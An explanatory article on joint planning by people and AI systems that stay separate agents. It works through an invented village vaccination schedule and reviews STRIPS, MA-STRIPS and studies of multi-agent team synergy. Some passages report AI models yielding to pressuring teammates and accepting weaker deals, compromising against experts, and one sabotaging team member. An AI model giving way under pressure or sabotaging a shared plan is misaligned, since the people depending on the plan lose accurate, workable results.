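# Joint planning by people and AI systems that remain separate agents

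## What it means to plan together and remain separate parties

In joint planning, several parties make one plan while each keeps its own information, its own aims and the right to say no. A party here is a person, an organisation or an AI system that takes part in the planning and can independently propose, object or refuse. Parties that make a plan together without becoming one agent form a collective. A unified agent, by contrast, is a single system that holds the goal, makes the plan and acts on it. Research on automated planning began with unified agents, and much of its vocabulary still comes from them. Planning among several parties became a research subject around 1980, and AI systems that can discuss a plan in ordinary language have since made it a practical one.

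### A vaccination plan for three villages

The three parties in this invented case are a health officer, a village council and the AI system of a truck depot. The officer has five days to vaccinate 450 people in village A, 300 in village B and 450 in village C. Two trucks each carry one team that can vaccinate 150 people a day. Village A therefore needs three days of one team's work, B needs two and C needs three, for a total of eight of the ten team-days available. A team stays in a village until it has finished there.

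The officer knows all of these figures but is unaware of two other facts. Only the village council knows that the road to C is closed on days 1 and 2, and only the depot's AI system knows that truck 1 has to go in for servicing on days 4 and 5.

The first draft of the plan rests on the officer's figures alone:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 (truck 1) | A | A | A | B | B |
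| Team 2 (truck 2) | C | C | C | – | – |

By those figures the draft is sound. All 1,200 people are vaccinated, no team leaves a village early, and team 2 has two days to spare. But the draft also puts team 2 on a closed road on day 1 and relies on a truck that will be in the workshop on day 4. The council can notice the road problem but not the truck problem, the depot's system can notice the truck problem but not the road problem, and the officer can notice neither.

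### What a plan consists of

The standard vocabulary comes from STRIPS, a problem-solving program for robots that navigate and move objects. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, started from a "world model", a set of statements that the program takes to be true at a given moment. A goal is a statement that should become true, such as that a box is at place b. An action (they wrote "operator") has a name, preconditions that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects. The effects are two lists, one of statements that the action makes true and one of statements that may no longer hold afterwards. A plan is a chain of actions that leads from the starting model to one in which the goal is true.

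Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, a survey of the field, give the rule in one line. If S is the set of facts that hold before an action, the set that holds afterwards is

S′ = (S \ del) ∪ add

which means: take S, remove the facts on the action's delete list, and put in those on its add list. The action is possible only if all of its preconditions are in S.

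According to the draft, four facts hold on the evening of day 3: team 1 is in A, A is finished, truck 1 is in working order, and B is waiting. The first three are the preconditions of the action "drive team 1 from A to B". Its delete list contains "team 1 is in A", and its add list contains "team 1 is in B". Afterwards, team 1 is in B and the other three facts still hold, so the next action, vaccinating in B, can begin.

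The description of the drive doesn't mention that A stays finished; this is assumed by convention. In an earlier theorem-proving system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to state what each action leaves unchanged, such as that objects keep their places when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes named only what an action changes and assumed that everything else stays the same, which saves a great deal of search. This assumption can fail when others also act in the world. The model changes only through the actions in it, so a road closure or a service appointment that somebody else arranged has no effect on the plan until somebody adds it to the model.

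Resources are the things in limited supply that actions occupy or use up, which in this example are trucks, teams and days. The add and delete lists don't represent time, so for many practical problems planners have to add it separately. Durfee's 1999 textbook chapter, *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, gives deliveries and manufacturing as examples. In both, some tasks must come before others, deadlines apply and resources run short, so the planners have to search for a schedule that meets all these conditions.

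Torreño and colleagues treat a plan as a partially ordered set of actions, in which some pairs have a fixed order and the rest can happen in either order or at the same time. A plan graph is a drawing of such a plan, with an arrow from each step to any step that needs its result. In the first draft, an arrow runs from "finish A" to "drive to B" because team 1 cannot leave A before it has finished. No arrow connects either step with C. Even someone who doesn't know the villages can therefore see from the graph that a delay in A would hold up B but not C.

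Ordering constraints between different parties' steps matter most, since each one makes one party wait for another. Durfee describes a procedure in which a coordinator first looks for a plan with few ordering constraints, then divides it so that most of them link steps within the same agent's share, and finally adds a message wherever a constraint links steps in different shares.

### What keeps the parties separate

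The parties are most clearly separated by what each one knows. In Torreño and colleagues' formal model, each agent has a "local view" of the task, which consists of its own actions, the facts private to it, the facts public to everybody and the common goal. A fact is private only if no other agent's actions use it or change it. Their example is a delivery involving two transport agencies and a factory. One agency collects a package of raw materials and drives it to a storage facility where the two agencies' areas meet. The other takes it to the factory, which turns it into the final product. They call this a group goal because every plan that reaches it contains actions by more than one agent.

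The model fits the vaccination case only in part. The state of the road to C would be public under the model's definition, because a truck's journey depends on it, and all three parties would know about the closure from the start. In the example, nobody has decided beforehand which facts are public. The council has no particular reason to think that a local road matters to a schedule it has not seen, and the officer does not know there is anything to ask about. The parties have to work out what is relevant as part of planning, and that takes knowledge from more than one of them.

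Pooling everything in one place would remove this difficulty and is sometimes possible, but Durfee gives several reasons why designers may leave a problem divided. Sending all the raw readings from widely spread sensors to a central computer would create far more traffic than letting each site interpret its own readings and pass on a selection. Expertise can also be scattered, as when specialists in different components design a car, and it is hard to train one person, or build one machine, to be competent at everything. And when many agents have to carry out the plan, they may be unable to reach a central coordinator when something changes.

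Researchers disagree more about whether agents that plan together must share the same aims. For Torreño and colleagues, cooperative planning involves agents that "are not self-interested" and share one goal, and their definition of the task doesn't allow for a goal that belongs to one agent alone. Long before, in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) had objected to this "benevolent agent assumption" because real agents have their own goals and will not necessarily help one another with information or work. For example, an automated secretary arranging a meeting with another secretary, human or automated, has to defend its owner's wishes. Even robots that share the goal of building a space station can clash over details when fuel runs low.

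The vaccination case lies between these two pictures. All three parties want the villagers vaccinated. The depot's system also has to keep the trucks in working order, which is a legitimate aim and the reason truck 1 has a service appointment. In a model with a single common goal, the appointment would have to be a bare fact about the world. If the depot counts as a party, the appointment is something it has a reason to defend but might agree to move for a good enough reason.

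A party's authority is its right to decide about particular steps or resources, and it seldom covers the whole plan. An officer who can assign the teams, for example, cannot reopen a road by putting it in a schedule. *A Cognitive Model for Collaborative Agents* (Ferguson and Allen, 2011) presents a computer model of what happens when one party's plan needs another party's action. Two agents have to get two boxes into another room. The first agent may privately decide that it will take box 1 and the second will take box 2, but the second doesn't know this and may do something else. If the first agent asks the second to take box 2 and it answers "Ok", both boxes will probably arrive. Ferguson and Allen still do not count this as collaboration, because the first agent cannot tell whether the second is moving its box as part of the joint job or for some unrelated reason.

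To share the job, the first agent has to propose that they do it together, and the second has to accept. They repeat this exchange to settle who takes which box. The second agent may also reject a proposal, which completes the exchange and leaves their set of shared tasks unchanged. Neither agent can add to that set alone. This is close to what philosophers call shared intention, but the model contains no shared mind. Ferguson and Allen insist that a collaborating agent still reasons privately and performs only its own actions. Through collaboration, it gains beliefs about what the two agents have agreed. Because each agent has its own beliefs, the two can leave the same conversation with different ideas of what they settled.

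Rosenschein and Genesereth express the right to refuse in terms of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each agent names the joint outcomes it is willing to accept, and the deal consists of the outcomes that every agent named, so any agent can rule out an outcome by not naming it. If the agents have no outcome in common, each falls back on a move it chose for itself. Once they agree, they must carry out the deal, which is stricter than most arrangements between real organisations, which can break their promises.

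The parties can remain separate without dividing the plan itself. Durfee distinguishes three arrangements. One planner may write the entire plan and assign parts for others to carry out. Several specialists may build one plan together, as when one program decides the order in which to machine the features of a metal part, another plans the machining operations, and a third makes sure that a clamp can hold the part at every stage. Or both the planning and the plan may be distributed, in which case the full plan may not exist in any one place. The pieces must still be compatible, so that no agent's actions wreck another's. The vaccination plan is nearest to the arrangement with several specialists. A one-page draft can show everybody the whole schedule, but different parties hold the reasons why particular lines will or will not work.

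### Unified agents and tools

STRIPS is a small, clear example of a unified agent, with one world model, one goal and one robot. If such an agent ran the vaccination campaign and had all the facts, its model would include the closure and the service date along with the village figures, so it would not have produced the first draft. No step would have to wait for anyone's consent. Whether an agent is unified does not depend on how many machines it controls. A program that steers ten trucks towards its own goal is still one agent. Several AI systems can form a collective if their roles are separate, as in the open agency model, where some systems propose plans, others assess them and people decide.

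A person who uses a tool is also not planning jointly, because the tool leaves the planning to its user. An officer who types two place names into a route finder gets a route, but must work out alone what it means for the trucks, teams and schedule. Wang and Lu argue in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, a conceptual paper from Microsoft Research Asia, that much current AI software has the same weakness, even though each program is powerful. For example, a writing assistant may produce a project plan but have no access to the code that somebody later writes to implement it. Users become "human glue", restating what they want to one program after another and keeping track of the dependencies themselves. Wang and Lu propose an explicit, lasting record of the work, including its goal, steps and current state, that both people and AI systems can inspect and change.

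Whether an AI system is a tool or a party depends on more than its capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of increasing agent autonomy by the role that the user takes: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as a choice developers make separately from what the system can do, so the same system could be a tool in one office and a collaborator in another. However, their scale describes one user and one agent, and a collective of three does not fit on it easily. For example, the depot's system might decide when truck 1 is available but have no say in which village comes first.

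### Origins of the field

Planning by several agents developed within distributed AI, the study of problems for which a single problem solver or computer seems unsuitable. Davis (1980) recalls in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* that the 22 participants at the field's first workshop, held in June 1980, disagreed about what the topic was. Kurt Konolige and Nils Nilsson told the meeting that earlier planners, such as STRIPS, assumed that nothing happens except through the planner's own actions. A planner working among other agents would need to represent what they believe and can do, plan its messages the way it plans its movements, and allow for events it did not plan. Konolige and Nilsson had tried their ideas only on paper, on small puzzles with blocks.

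Working programs from those years were modest. In 1979 Daniel Corkill divided an existing planner between agents. Each agent kept a rough model of the other's plan and could ask the other to delay a step that would interfere with its own. Torreño and colleagues note that this required a lot of communication and handled lost messages badly. In 1983 Michael Georgeff compared the actions in separately made plans pair by pair and inserted pauses where two actions could not safely overlap. Both methods depend on agents being willing to cooperate, and Davis described the whole field as the study of cooperation between systems "perfectly willing to accommodate one another".

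Research in the 1990s began to include people as planners, under the name "mixed-initiative planning". In *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan*, a plan is a set of constraints on what may still happen, and the user and the program each add or relax constraints in the areas they handle best. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, gave the reason for dividing the work this way. Large logistics plans have more detail than a person can manage. A program can handle the detail, but nobody can tell it the full starting situation in advance, and many of the decisions depend on human intuition that is hard to quantify. They used "mixed-initiative" to mean that the person and the program take part in the dialogue as rough equals, although they are good at different things.

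One program helped a manager route trains across a map of North American cities. In one recorded session, the manager wanted to send trains from Chicago to Detroit. The program drew a route through Toledo and warned that bad weather there would add five hours. The manager accepted the delay without saying why. Later, the program asked the manager for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse, then reported that construction was delaying traffic in Cincinnati, so the manager chose a different route. The program had information about delays that the manager lacked, and the manager had reasons that the program lacked, but they could plan together without sharing everything.

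More than 100 people used TRAINS-95, whose designers had deliberately weakened its route planner so that users would have to step in. The planner could handle only stretches of fewer than four hops and chose among possible paths at random. The trials therefore show that people could plan in conversation with a program, but not that the pair did better than a good planner would have done alone. Ferguson and colleagues argued that conversation would be necessary even with a perfect route planner. In an hour of problem-solving talk between people that they had informally analysed, only 23% of the utterances suggested courses of action, while 25% evaluated or compared options and 13% established the state of the world.

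TRAINS-95 understood a vocabulary of about 1,700 words. Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that produce text, including plans, in response to instructions, removed that limit. From 2023 on, developers built agents around LLMs, and some soon let users help with the planning. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a plan that the person and the agent both edit and then carry out together. In the experiment reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an LLM drafted a plan in steps, users could add, rewrite or split steps, and the agent then turned each main step into a single action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) puts the joint editing before the agent takes any action. Its designers expected this to clarify vague requests and bring in what the user knows about the job. They also thought a user who had reviewed the plan would need to watch the agent less closely later.

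*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) criticizes planning by chat, the usual form in commercial assistants, for giving people too little view of a complicated plan and too little control over its parts. Systems such as *Cocoa* and *Magentic-UI* let people change the steps directly, but their plans are linear lists, which can put step A before step B but cannot show that step C depends on neither. The right to refuse is also unevenly divided. In *Magentic-UI*, the agent proposes a plan, and work begins when the user presses a button marked "Accept Plan". In the vaccination plan, the depot's AI system would need more standing than that agent has. It would have to be able to answer that truck 1 is not available on day 4, and the other parties would have to treat that answer as a refusal rather than a suggestion.

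## When a group plans better than its best member

Joint planning takes time and messages, so it has to offer something that one planner could not. Often the necessary knowledge is scattered, as with the closed road and the truck service. Some of it may be private constraints, which a party can state without explaining. For example, the depot's AI system can report that truck 1 is unavailable on days 4 and 5 without sharing its maintenance records. Authority may also be divided, so that an officer who knew every fact would still need the depot's agreement to use its trucks. Or there may be too much work for one planner, as there would be with three hundred villages instead of three.

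A better planner could solve only the last of these problems. A more capable officer, or a more capable AI system in the officer's place, might well manage three hundred villages. But either would still need the depot's consent and a service date that only the depot has on file. Many experiments on groups of AI agents deal only with workload, so their results are a poor guide to cases like this one.

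### The best member as the yardstick

A group can beat its average member and still be a waste of effort, because its best member might have done better alone. Psychologists who study human teams therefore use a stricter standard, strong synergy, which is a group result at least as good as that of the group's best member working alone. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, express the shortfall as a "relative synergy gap":

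gap = (best member's score − group's score) / best member's score

A gap of 0% means the group matched its best member, a positive gap means it did worse, and a negative gap means it did better. For scores that count errors, the gap is the group's extra error divided by the best member's error.

The score is the number of people vaccinated in five days. If everyone follows the officer's first draft exactly, team 1 vaccinates 450 people in A and then loses its truck, while team 2 loses two days to the closed road and vaccinates 150 people in C on day 3. The officer's score is therefore 600. The other two parties lack the village figures and could not have made a plan. If the officer instead shows them the draft and the council mentions the road, but nobody mentions the truck, team 2 starts in C on day 3 and uses its two spare days to finish there. The group's score is then 900, and the gap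 is (600 − 900) / 600 = −50%, which is strong synergy.

The same group does much worse when compared with a planner who knows everything. Truck 1's two days in the workshop leave exactly the eight team-days that the villages need, so such a planner could schedule visits to reach all 1,200 people. The group reached 900, a gap of (1,200 − 900) / 1,200 = 25%, although the officer was still right to consult the others. Published comparisons use both kinds of benchmark, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

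### What coordination costs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study first released in December 2025 and later revised, compared single AI agents with groups in 260 configurations. Each configuration combined a language model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the work. They tried four group designs:

- **Independent:** agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together.
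- **Centralised:** one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** agents debate as equals.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but agents can also talk to one another.

Groups and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computation, so a group could not do better just by using more computation. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent.

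| Task set | Single agent's success | Best group design | Worst group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent (+1.7%) | Centralised (−19.2%) |
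| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

Across all six task sets, the groups averaged 0.3% below the single agents, but they did much better in some cases and much worse in others. Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent could follow news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one at a time and covered less material.

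PlanCraft sets crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could see the inventory. The messages among the three used up computation that the planning needed.

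This cost grows faster than the group. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the group more than doubles the turns, unless the group is very small, because the exponent is greater than 1. Single agents took about 7 turns on average and centralised groups about 28. Extending the curve to ten agents gives 157 turns, though the main experiments used no more than four. With a fixed budget, each agent in a larger group has less left for its own reasoning.

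Central checking made some difference. Kim and colleagues estimated that independent groups, which had no central check, amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised groups amplified them 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced as they worked. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once the statistical analysis included other measures of coordination, error amplification had no detectable effect of its own.

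The same analysis suggested a rule of thumb that adding agents brings little benefit or does harm when a single agent already succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. There is then less room to improve, and coordination still adds overhead. The rule is rough, as the table shows. The centralised design lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scores below 45%, and the decentralised design gained almost 6% on Workbench, where a single agent scores well above 45%.

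The statistical model behind the rule explains a little over a third of the variation in results it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler model, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. Kim and colleagues treat the term that yields the 45% figure as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect, since their data come from only six task sets. The full model is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores, and it picked the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

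Later tests have been less favourable to groups. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, applied the 45% rule to agents that help simulated users. The groups did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 conditions and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 percentage points in the main analysis. In the two conditions where the rule predicted a gain, they lost by 13 and 22 points. When the limit on computation was lifted, the groups at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times its typical computation. With the benchmark's default simulated user, however, the tied condition became a 10-point gain for the group.

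*PACE* (2026), which pools comparisons from many studies, also finds that groups do worse than single agents on average. Groups beat a single pass by one model in 37% of 358 comparisons, and beat baselines that sampled a model's answers in only 24% of 360. Their successes cluster in four situations. In two, the comparison was uneven because the studies had not fully controlled computation or had cut the single agent's reasoning short. The other two give groups a real advantage that planners can use: work that splits into parallel parts, and specialised workflows with an outside check on the results.

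A heavy workload can also favour a group, though adding agents helps only up to a point. In *MECoBench* (2026), agents act in simulated physical environments with a fixed total number of steps. As the number of agents rose from one towards five, performance first improved and then declined, but groups held up better than single agents as the number of objects increased.

The 39–70% losses on planning are a strong reason not to divide a task that one agent can see in full, but they are much weaker evidence about the vaccination plan. Kim and colleagues' agents all had access to the same tools and surroundings, and none had a resource of its own, such as a truck, that it could withhold. The study also used models from the generations of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were no longer current by late 2026.

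### Compromise between experts and non-experts

Even when one member knows the answer, the group may not use it. Pappu and colleagues put four language models in a team with no assigned roles, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five sets of exam-style questions, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their expert member.

The "expert" here is whichever member did best on each question, so the team is compared with an ideal team that always listens to the right member. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, the team scored 28%, its best single model 29% and the ideal team 47.5%. The gap of 41.1% is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5. Measured against the best single model, the gap is only about 3%. On a set of mathematics problems, the team scored 63%, clearly below its best model's 73.5%.

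The 6.3–41.1% range comes from teams that were not told who the expert was, although Pappu and colleagues write that teams fell this far short even when they knew. When a prompt named the strongest member for each question, the gap was between 3.7% and 24.2%, and the teams beat their best single model on four of the five question sets. Outside a laboratory, people usually can't say in advance which model will be best on an exam question. In planning, it is often obvious who knows most about each part, since the depot knows about its trucks and the council knows about its road.

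But naming the expert did not always help. In a classic exercise for human teams, members rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. When AI teams did the exercise, one model received the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. The team's error was 79% higher than that model's when the prompt did not identify the expert, and 82% higher when it did. Research has found that human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is. The AI teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that were already old when the paper appeared, so the gap may differ for current models.

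The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their experts because other members sought compromises instead of deferring. In one conversation, the expert explained that a portable heating unit should not move up the list, because spacesuits control their own temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side. Another member acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams fell further behind their expert when non-experts suggested such middle positions more often (a correlation of 0.55 in the moon exercise), and the gap was smaller when they deferred more often. These are correlations, and Pappu and colleagues only suspect that training models to be agreeable is to blame. Larger teams diluted the expert's view further. The same habit helped when one member had instructions to sabotage the ranking, because the others diluted its influence too.

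Averaging is riskier in a plan than in a ranking, where a compromise is at least partly right. If the council knows that the road to C opens on day 3 and the others want team 2 there on day 1, averaging the two dates sends the team on day 2, when the road is still closed.

### Pooling scattered information

Psychologists call a task a "hidden profile" when the facts everyone shares point to the wrong answer and members can find the right one only by combining what each knows privately. The vaccination plan is an example, because the first draft looks sound if you consider only the officer's figures. Human groups are bad at such tasks because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

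In the version that Pappu and colleagues used, a team ranks four candidates for student president, and each member has private information about one of them. Without a list of which member held which information, the teams' error was 66% above the expert baseline. With the list, it was 17% above (standard error about 18 percentage points), so the remaining gap may be due to chance. The list seems to have removed most of the problem, even though the models were the same small ones as in the moon exercise.

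Discussion, even a long one, does not guarantee that the members of a group learn what they need. *PACE* describes a hidden-profile experiment that compared real communication with a placebo in which the messages had mismatched content. The real messages brought no measurable benefit over the placebo, though the comparison was not perfectly even because the placebo condition used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

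The best current models do this considerably better. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 tasks. Each model first worked alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing went wrong, and finally with a scripted teammate that caused a problem. Only tasks that a model could solve alone counted towards its score, which separates teamwork from general ability. The top score was 82.2 out of 100.

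In the tests of information sharing, a teammate holds the deciding fact without realising it matters, and the model has to keep asking until it has everything relevant. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, and open-weight models passed 30%. In a related task, a team combines clues held by different members to work out who caused a car crash. All the flagship models named the right driver when their teammates cooperated, compared with 93% of human groups in the original study. When one teammate became upset and went quiet, the models tested succeeded in only 20% of runs.

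The depot's AI system is like the teammate who does not know that its fact matters. A strong model in the officer's position would probably ask about the trucks, and a weaker one might never find out. But the benchmark measures how one member behaves while the rest of the team stays fixed, so it cannot show whether the whole team would beat its best member.

### Groups that include people

The longest record of people working with AI comes from experiments on advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average shortfall was 0.23 times the typical spread of scores (g = −0.23).

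When the person was better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse together than the AI did alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. People who identified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

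The AI systems in that analysis were mostly not generative, but newer experiments have had similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments varied widely, and other differences between them may explain this association.

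These averages leave out much of what makes joint planning worthwhile. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments gave each side its own sub-tasks in advance. The analysis also excluded jobs that neither side could do alone, such as making a schedule when the person lacks the service dates and the AI lacks the news about the road.

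Many of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also had this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. A health officer who runs a campaign every month gets this kind of feedback.

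How a group is organised can matter as much as who is in it. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data, alone or with one or two simulated people. One simulated person concentrated on the data and the other on what the question meant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent alone scored 0.71, pairs scored 0.68 or 0.69, and the group of three scored 0.63 despite sending more messages. In one session, both simulated colleagues contributed, but their comments did not lead to a check of the agent's work, and an unsuitable method went into the final answer.

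Kotalwar and colleagues then added two kinds of structure. Before starting, the group wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. It also chose which actions required approval, and from whom. The group of three scored 0.76 with both in place, 0.69 with only the written record and 0.64 with only the approvals assigned in advance. The rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is fairly clear, but the lead over the single agent is within the margin of error, because each score has a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06. All the participants, including the "people", ran on one model, DeepSeek V3.2. The experiment supports giving a group structure, but it is weak evidence that a structured group beats a good agent, and it provides little evidence about real colleagues.

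Studies disagree partly because they use "team" to mean different things. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on human–AI teams into five types that differ in how members depend on one another, who leads and how they communicate. They doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. Accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestion is very different from planning a vaccination campaign in which three organisations each control a part.

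### Do better models make groups unnecessary?

When a group contributes only extra thinking, better models seem to reduce the need for the group. Evidence from creative work partly supports this. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people rated ideas for problems such as plastic waste without knowing their source. For GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, how the discussion was organised changed the average rating by up to 0.096. For o3 at its highest reasoning setting, the difference was only 0.023.

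With o3 at that setting, the best group design still scored higher than the single agent (0.345 versus 0.306). This comparison somewhat favours the groups because it compares the best of several designs with a single baseline. Generating ideas is also easier to divide among agents than making a schedule whose parts must fit together. Groups of six did no better than groups of three.

Results with newer models are still mixed. In the trading experiment of *LiveMACE* (2026), working as a group raised returns by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but lowered them by 4.4 points for Qwen3-Max. With all four models, the groups' worst losses were also larger. For a vaccination campaign, a slightly better average might not be worth a greater risk of missing a whole village.

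A more capable model may also be a more compliant partner. In Wu and colleagues' negotiation tasks, two sides divide supplies, and the goal is the split with the highest combined value. Flagship models that could see both sides' needs found it every time. They found it in 84% of runs with an ordinary teammate, but in only 14% with one who pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to leave. They usually asked what the other side needed and then accepted its weaker offer. Models that were better at other kinds of teamwork tended to do worse here, and more reasoning made them give in more often. Little value was lost in these tasks, since deals made under pressure still averaged 95% of the best possible value, but in a plan with fixed limits, giving way on one point can make the whole plan unworkable.

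The drop from 100% to 84% is perhaps the more useful figure for planning. It compares a planner who has all the facts with one who must get some of them from a cooperative partner. If somebody can gather all the facts and has authority over every step, a strong single planner is likely to do better. Where the facts or the authority remain divided, no such planner exists, and the realistic alternative is someone like the officer, working from incomplete figures.

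### A short test before planning jointly

The evidence suggests asking four things, in this order:

1. **Does the plan depend on a fact, a resource or a consent that only someone else can give?** If not, the best single planner should make it. Any spare computation is better spent on a second attempt or a check.
2. **Can the planner name everything that is missing?** If so, it can ask for those things, plan alone and submit the result to anyone whose consent it needs. Joint planning is for cases where nobody knows in advance which facts will matter.
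3. **Can the parts go ahead side by side?** If every step waits for the last, one party should write the draft and the others should respond to it.
4. **Is it clear whose word counts on each point?** If not, the group should settle this before it discusses the plan, or it may average good information with bad.

In the vaccination case, the answer to the first question is yes. The officer could think to ask the depot when the trucks are free, but has no reason to ask about a road that has always been open, so a list of questions would not be enough. The schedule is small and its parts compete for the same two trucks, which favors having one party write the draft. The council should then have the final say on whether the road is passable, and the depot's AI system on when its trucks can leave.

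## Dividing the problem and drafting proposals

Parties can work on a plan separately only if each knows which of its own steps concern the others. The vaccination plan has few such steps. The depot, for example, doesn't need to know how a team runs its clinic. A formal account of this division, published in 2008, also helps explain why some large groups are easier to plan for than some small ones.

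### Private and public actions

Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *From One to Many*, extended the STRIPS vocabulary of facts and actions to several agents. A planning problem in their version, MA-STRIPS, consists of

Π = ⟨P, {A₁, …, Aₖ}, I, G⟩

where P is the set of facts, I the facts that hold at the start, G the goal, and A₁ to Aₖ the actions of each of the k agents. The only change from STRIPS is that every action now belongs to somebody.

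A fact is private to an agent if no other agent's actions use or change it, as in Torreño and colleagues' model. An action is private if all its preconditions and effects are private facts, and otherwise it is public. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, each truck in a delivery fleet is an agent. Driving is private because no truck's actions depend on where another truck is. Loading a package is public if another truck could also have picked it up there. The other agents don't need to know which junctions a truck passes between two loadings.

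A public action can also have private preconditions or effects. *Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (2021) sets out the usual rule, under which other agents see only the action's public preconditions and effects. The depot would see that team 1 brings back truck 1 on the evening of day 3, but not that the team had to finish in village A first.

*Novelty Messages Filtering for Multi Agent Privacy-preserving Planning* (2019) points out, however, that agents can learn about one another's private facts even from encrypted messages. An agent cannot read the name of a fact, but it can notice that the fact exists, see when it switches between true and false, and infer which hidden actions cause the switch. Similarly, if a depot reports a truck unavailable every fourth Thursday, other agents can probably infer its maintenance cycle.

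### Why coupling matters more than numbers

Seen this way, each agent's plan is a series of public actions with private stretches in between. Brafman and Domshlak call the public actions "coordination points" and build their planning method around them:

1. Assume that no agent needs more than δ coordination points, starting with δ = 1.
2. Look for a set of public actions, with times, in which somebody supplies every public precondition before it is needed and nobody undoes it too early.
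3. Check that each agent can fill its own gaps with private actions.
4. If no set of public actions passes both tests, raise δ by one and try again.

In the worst case, the time this takes grows roughly as

f(I) · exp(δ) + exp(δω)

In this formula, I is the computation needed to solve the hardest planning problem that any one agent faces alone, and no longer the starting facts. f is the extra computation needed to plan around fixed commitments. δ is the number of coordination points that the busiest agent needs. ω measures how tangled the dependencies between agents are, and it is low when they form a simple chain and high when every agent depends on every other.

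Neither exponent includes the number of agents. That number appears elsewhere in the full formula, so extra agents still add work, but far more slowly than extra coupling does. With δ = 2 and ω = 1, doubling the number of agents multiplies the largest term by 2⁷ = 128, whether the group grows from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. If the time grew as 2ᵏ, going from 500 to 1,000 agents would multiply it by 2⁵⁰⁰.

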